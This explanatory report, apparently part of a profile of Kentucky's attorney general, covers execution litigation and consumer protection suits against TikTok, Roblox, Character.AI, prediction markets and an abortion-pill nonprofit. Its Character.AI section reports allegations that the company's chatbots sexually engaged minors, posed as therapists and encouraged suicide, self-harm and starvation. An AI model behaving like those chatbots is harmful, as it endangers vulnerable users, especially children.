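The Kentucky General Assembly tried to remove one source of delay in executions with *Senate Bill 251* (2026), which lets the corrections department set execution procedures by internal policy instead of formal regulation. This undoes the practical effect of the 2009 ruling. A lawyer from Coleman's office told lawmakers that a single change to the regulations could take a year or more. The Catholic Conference of Kentucky opposed the bill because it would bypass judicial and legislative review, WVXU (2026) reported. An amendment requires the department to publish its execution policies on its website. Beshear vetoed the bill on April 13, and the next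 day the Senate voted 30 to 7 and the House 74 to 16 to override him. As a state statute, the law cannot dispose of claims that the execution protocol violates the Constitution.

Coleman was also trying to end the 2006 lawsuit. At a hearing on March 30, Jack Heyburn, one of his deputies, asked Shepherd to dismiss it, which would clear the way for about a dozen executions, according to Kentucky Today's *AG Office urges court to dismiss roadblock to legal executions* (2026). Shepherd had not ruled 99 days later, on July 7. Coleman's office then noted in a filing that Kentucky law calls for a decision within 90 days when possible, according to WKYT's *Judge asked to rule on lawsuit that could allow executions to resume* (2026).

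The August ruling gave Coleman only part of what he wanted. Shepherd dismissed five of the prisoners' claims but let four constitutional claims continue toward a trial, and he kept the pause in place. The Kentucky Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed on August 20. The prisoners are challenging the injection drugs, how staff administer them and the safeguards for prisoners with intellectual disabilities, according to WUKY's *Kentucky Supreme Court allows case challenging death penalty procedures to continue* (2026).

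Coleman lost again on September 24, when the justices refused to make Shepherd clarify whether the injunction prevents Beshear from signing Baze's warrant, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky Supreme Court Denies AG Request in Death Penalty Dispute* (2026). The execution procedures were still being litigated in October, when a failed execution in Tennessee renewed the debate in Kentucky, according to Czar's *Tennessee execution failure reignites debate over Kentucky’s stalled death penalty* (2026). The Franklin court had earlier scheduled the exchange of evidence to run into 2027. Coleman has made Baze's execution part of his reelection campaign, but it is unlikely to take place soon unless a higher court intervenes.

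### Briefs in national cases

Coleman also joins attorneys general from other states in friend-of-the-court briefs, which give judges the views of people who are not parties to a case. In September 2026, he joined one on proof of citizenship for voters. Federal law already limits voting in federal elections to citizens, so these disputes are usually about whether people must show documents when they register. Republican and Democratic attorneys general often take opposite sides in such cases. The briefs are a reasonable guide to Coleman's positions on national questions, but they reveal little about his office's own work because one or two states usually write a brief and the others sign it.

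## Lawsuits against Character.AI and other companies

Coleman has more freedom in civil cases than in criminal ones because he can sue a company without waiting for a local prosecutor's request. His main tool is the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices in trade or commerce.

### What the attorney general must prove

The attorney general may sue when he has reason to believe that a company is breaking the act and that a lawsuit would serve the public interest. Private customers can sue under the act only if they bought or leased something and lost money or property as a result. The attorney general does not have to show this, which matters when most people use a product for free.

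To prove deception, Coleman has to identify statements or omissions that were likely to mislead consumers about something important. A claim of unfairness depends on harm, so a company can break the act without lying. In Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a ruling in Coleman's case against TikTok, Judge Kathryn Gabhart looked for a substantial injury to consumers that benefits did not outweigh.

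A court can order a company to stop the practice, repay customers and surrender its profits (disgorgement). It can also impose civil penalties, which Coleman listed in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI as up to $2,000 for each willful violation and up to $25,000 for each breach of an injunction. The total depends heavily on how a judge counts violations. If a company misled 10,000 customers with one statement, the maximum would be $20 million if the judge counted each customer separately, but $2,000 if the judge counted only the statement.

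### TikTok and Roblox

Coleman sued TikTok on October 8, 2024, the same day as more than a dozen other attorneys general. He alleges that TikTok designed its app to keep young people using it compulsively. The features he challenges include the algorithm that picks videos for each user, endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and notifications that prompt users to return. He also alleges that TikTok's executives misled the public about the app's screen-time tools and moderation of harmful content.

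TikTok denied liability and asked Gabhart to dismiss the case. She refused on February 20, 2026, more than nine months after she heard the arguments.

TikTok first argued that a Kentucky court had no jurisdiction over it. Gabhart disagreed, relying on Coleman's claims that the company had contracts with hundreds of thousands of Kentuckians, collected their location data and let advertisers target particular Kentucky counties.

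TikTok also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Gabhart ruled that Coleman's claims concerned TikTok's own design decisions and statements about safety, and did not depend on the content of any particular video. The Nevada Supreme Court had drawn the same distinction in another TikTok case in November 2025. That decision did not bind Gabhart, but she found its reasoning persuasive.

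The company's third defense invoked the First Amendment and cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered state laws that limited how platforms could remove or rank posts. Gabhart replied that Coleman was not trying to control what TikTok published, and that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. But she acknowledged that choosing videos by algorithm can be expression, and she left open whether the evidence would show that Coleman's claims went too far.

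The claim about the recommendation algorithm is probably the most vulnerable, since choosing what to show people resembles an editor's work. The deception claims are safer because they depend on what the company said about itself. Gabhart had to assume Coleman's allegations were true at this stage, so Coleman still has to prove them.

In October 2025, Coleman sued Roblox, a platform where users create and play games, in Madison Circuit Court. He alleged that its more than 85 million daily players often encountered violent or sexual situations with few safeguards, according to *Kentucky attorney general sues Roblox alleging a "playground for predators"*, a news item from MCAC, a Maryland intelligence-sharing center. Within weeks of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk's death, some games simulated his assassination.

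Roblox has answered similar suits by pointing to its safeguards, such as chat filters and a ban on sharing images in chat. In January 2026 it began requiring age checks for chat. Many families and several other states were also pressing the company, so Coleman cannot take sole credit for the change. Section 230 may cause him more trouble here than in the TikTok case because users, not Roblox, made the Kirk games, and a claim about the games' content comes close to treating the company as their publisher.

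### The complaint against Character.AI

On January 8, 2026, Coleman sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in Franklin Circuit Court. More than 20 million people a month used the company's service, Character.AI, to talk with chatbots that played real or fictional characters. The case went to Shepherd, the judge in the execution dispute.

Coleman alleges that the chatbots had sexual conversations with minors and encouraged suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. Some played characters from children's shows such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and others presented themselves as therapists or doctors. Until late 2025, the company relied on whatever birth date a user typed in. Its tool for parents showed how long a child spent with each character but not what they discussed.

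Coleman describes in detail the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, 14, and Juliana Peralta, 13, drawing largely on lawsuits their families filed in Florida and Colorado. He says tens of thousands of Kentucky residents use the service, including thousands under 18, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth*.

The case against the founders depends on what they knew. Both had worked on LaMDA, a conversational AI model that Google at first kept from the public, and Coleman alleges they knew Google did so because of safety concerns. He quotes Shazeer saying on a podcast in 2023 that the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". The remark supports the charge of haste, but it does not show that Shazeer expected children to be harmed.

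Coleman makes five claims:

1. The defendants misled the public about the service's safety and hid its risks, in violation of the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act.
2. They violated the same act by unfairly collecting children's personal disclosures and using them to train the company's AI model and make money.
3. They will violate the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act if they continue to process young children's data without parental consent.
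4. They violated other state privacy laws and privacy rights under the Kentucky constitution.
5. They unjustly enriched themselves and should surrender the proceeds.

The fourth claim looks the weakest because the two statutes it cites mainly cover data breach notification and cloud companies' handling of student data for schools.

The third claim is under the data protection act, which requires parental consent for collecting data from children under 13. The act had taken effect only on January 1, as The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* noted. Before suing, the attorney general must give a company 30 days' written notice and a chance to correct the violation. That period could not have run in the week before he sued, and Coleman does not mention a notice in the public parts of the complaint. He asks for a declaration that the conduct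 would be illegal if it continued and for an order against it, but not for penalties under this act. He may be trying to avoid the notice rule, but the company could argue that the rule applies to any lawsuit.

Section 230 should be less of an obstacle in the Character.AI case than in the TikTok and Roblox cases, because the company's own software writes what the characters say, even though users write many of the characters' descriptions.

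Kentucky's suit against the company behind Character.AI seems to be the first by a state against a company whose main product is a chatbot. Coleman's office called Kentucky the first state to sue a chatbot company that had preyed on children and led them to self-harm, according to K105's *KY sues company that created Character.AI, chatbot blamed on 2 teenage suicides*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described it more broadly as the first chatbot harm case from any state, but Utah had already sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, on June 30, 2025, and included claims about its chatbot, My AI, in a wider case over the app, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *First-of-its-Kind Lawsuit Under Utah Consumer Privacy Act* (2025). Utah alleged that Snap had introduced My AI without adequate testing, according to State AG Report's *Utah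 Snaps at Snapchat's Youth Safety and Data Practices*. In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers from O'Melveny called Kentucky's suit a template that other states could adapt.

Character.AI replied that it was reviewing the allegations and that safety was its highest priority. It said it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for U.S. users under 18, a change it made in November 2025, before the lawsuit. It also said it was disappointed that Coleman had sued after months of discussions with his office. Coleman objects that children can still enter a false birth date and that the company could reverse the policy at any time. Even if the restriction works, it would not resolve his claims about the previous three years.

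In his statement on the lawsuit, Coleman said the United States must lead in AI but that this "can't come at the expense of our kids' lives", Kentucky Lantern reported.

Coleman's office had blacked out parts of its complaint against Character.AI because they drew on documents the company had supplied in confidence. On October 7, 2026, he filed an unredacted version. It includes messages in which chatbots allegedly insulted vulnerable users and encouraged them to harm or starve themselves, according to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). Coleman alleges that at least some of the users were children. Horwitz noted that the circumstances behind the chats are unclear. The chats would be stronger evidence if they came from children using the app normally than if testers had tried to provoke the chatbots. One example comes from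 a user's March 2025 email to the company's help center, which could help Coleman show that the company knew of the problem.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, five days after Coleman filed the unredacted complaint. Kentucky's lawsuit was probably not the main cause. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

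Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists Kentucky among them. In November, Kentucky also joined 40 other states and the District of Columbia in opposing the sale of users' data. The chat histories came from more than 21 million U.S. accounts, including about 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reported that the proposed terms did not require the buyer to keep the company's privacy protections. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review the sale.

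Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) had set the auction for December 1 and the court hearing for December 3 and 4. On December 2, the company announced the winners in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by a New York investment firm, bid more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain other assets. The hearing was moved to December 7 and 8, so the court had not yet approved either sale.

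The company said that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to Smirks and Pangs. This would meet one of the states' main demands, but perhaps not completely, because children who gave a false birth date could have their chats transferred with the adults' accounts unless the company identifies them as minors.

Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for a state enforcing its consumer protection laws. Coleman can usually continue the case and win a money judgment, but he can collect it only through the bankruptcy process, where Kentucky would have to compete with other creditors. An order against Character Technologies might also have little effect once another company runs the app.

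The founders are not bankrupt, so the halt ordinarily does not protect them. They may now be the more important defendants if Kentucky hopes to recover money. But both live in California, and Coleman will have to show that their personal conduct gives a Kentucky court jurisdiction over them. In the TikTok case, contracts and local advertising settled this question, but those were a company's activities rather than an individual's.

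### Prediction markets and abortion pills

In June 2026 Coleman sued Kalshi and Polymarket, which run prediction markets where users buy and sell contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 60 cents implies about a 60 percent chance of winning. Buying one looks much like betting to a customer, and Kentucky requires sports betting companies to have a state license.

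In disputes with other states, the companies have argued that their contracts are financial products under federal law and that only the Commodity Futures Trading Commission may regulate them. The commission agrees and has sued Kentucky, which put Coleman in conflict with a federal agency under a Republican President. The main legal question is whether Congress meant to displace state gambling law when it gave the commission authority over such contracts. Federal trial judges disagreed in 2025, when one in New Jersey sided with Kalshi and one in Maryland sided with the state.

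In September 2026, Coleman sued Mayday Health over advertising for abortion pills. Kentucky bans nearly all abortions. Mayday is a nonprofit that tells people how to obtain the pills but does not sell them. It has defended similar advertising in South Dakota as protected speech.

Mayday has a strong precedent in *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), where the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Virginia could not punish a newspaper editor for advertising abortion services that were legal in New York. Coleman would have a stronger case if he could show that Mayday's advertisements misled people about the law or the pills' safety. Even then, the consumer protection act covers only trade or commerce, so it is hard to apply to a group that gives information away.
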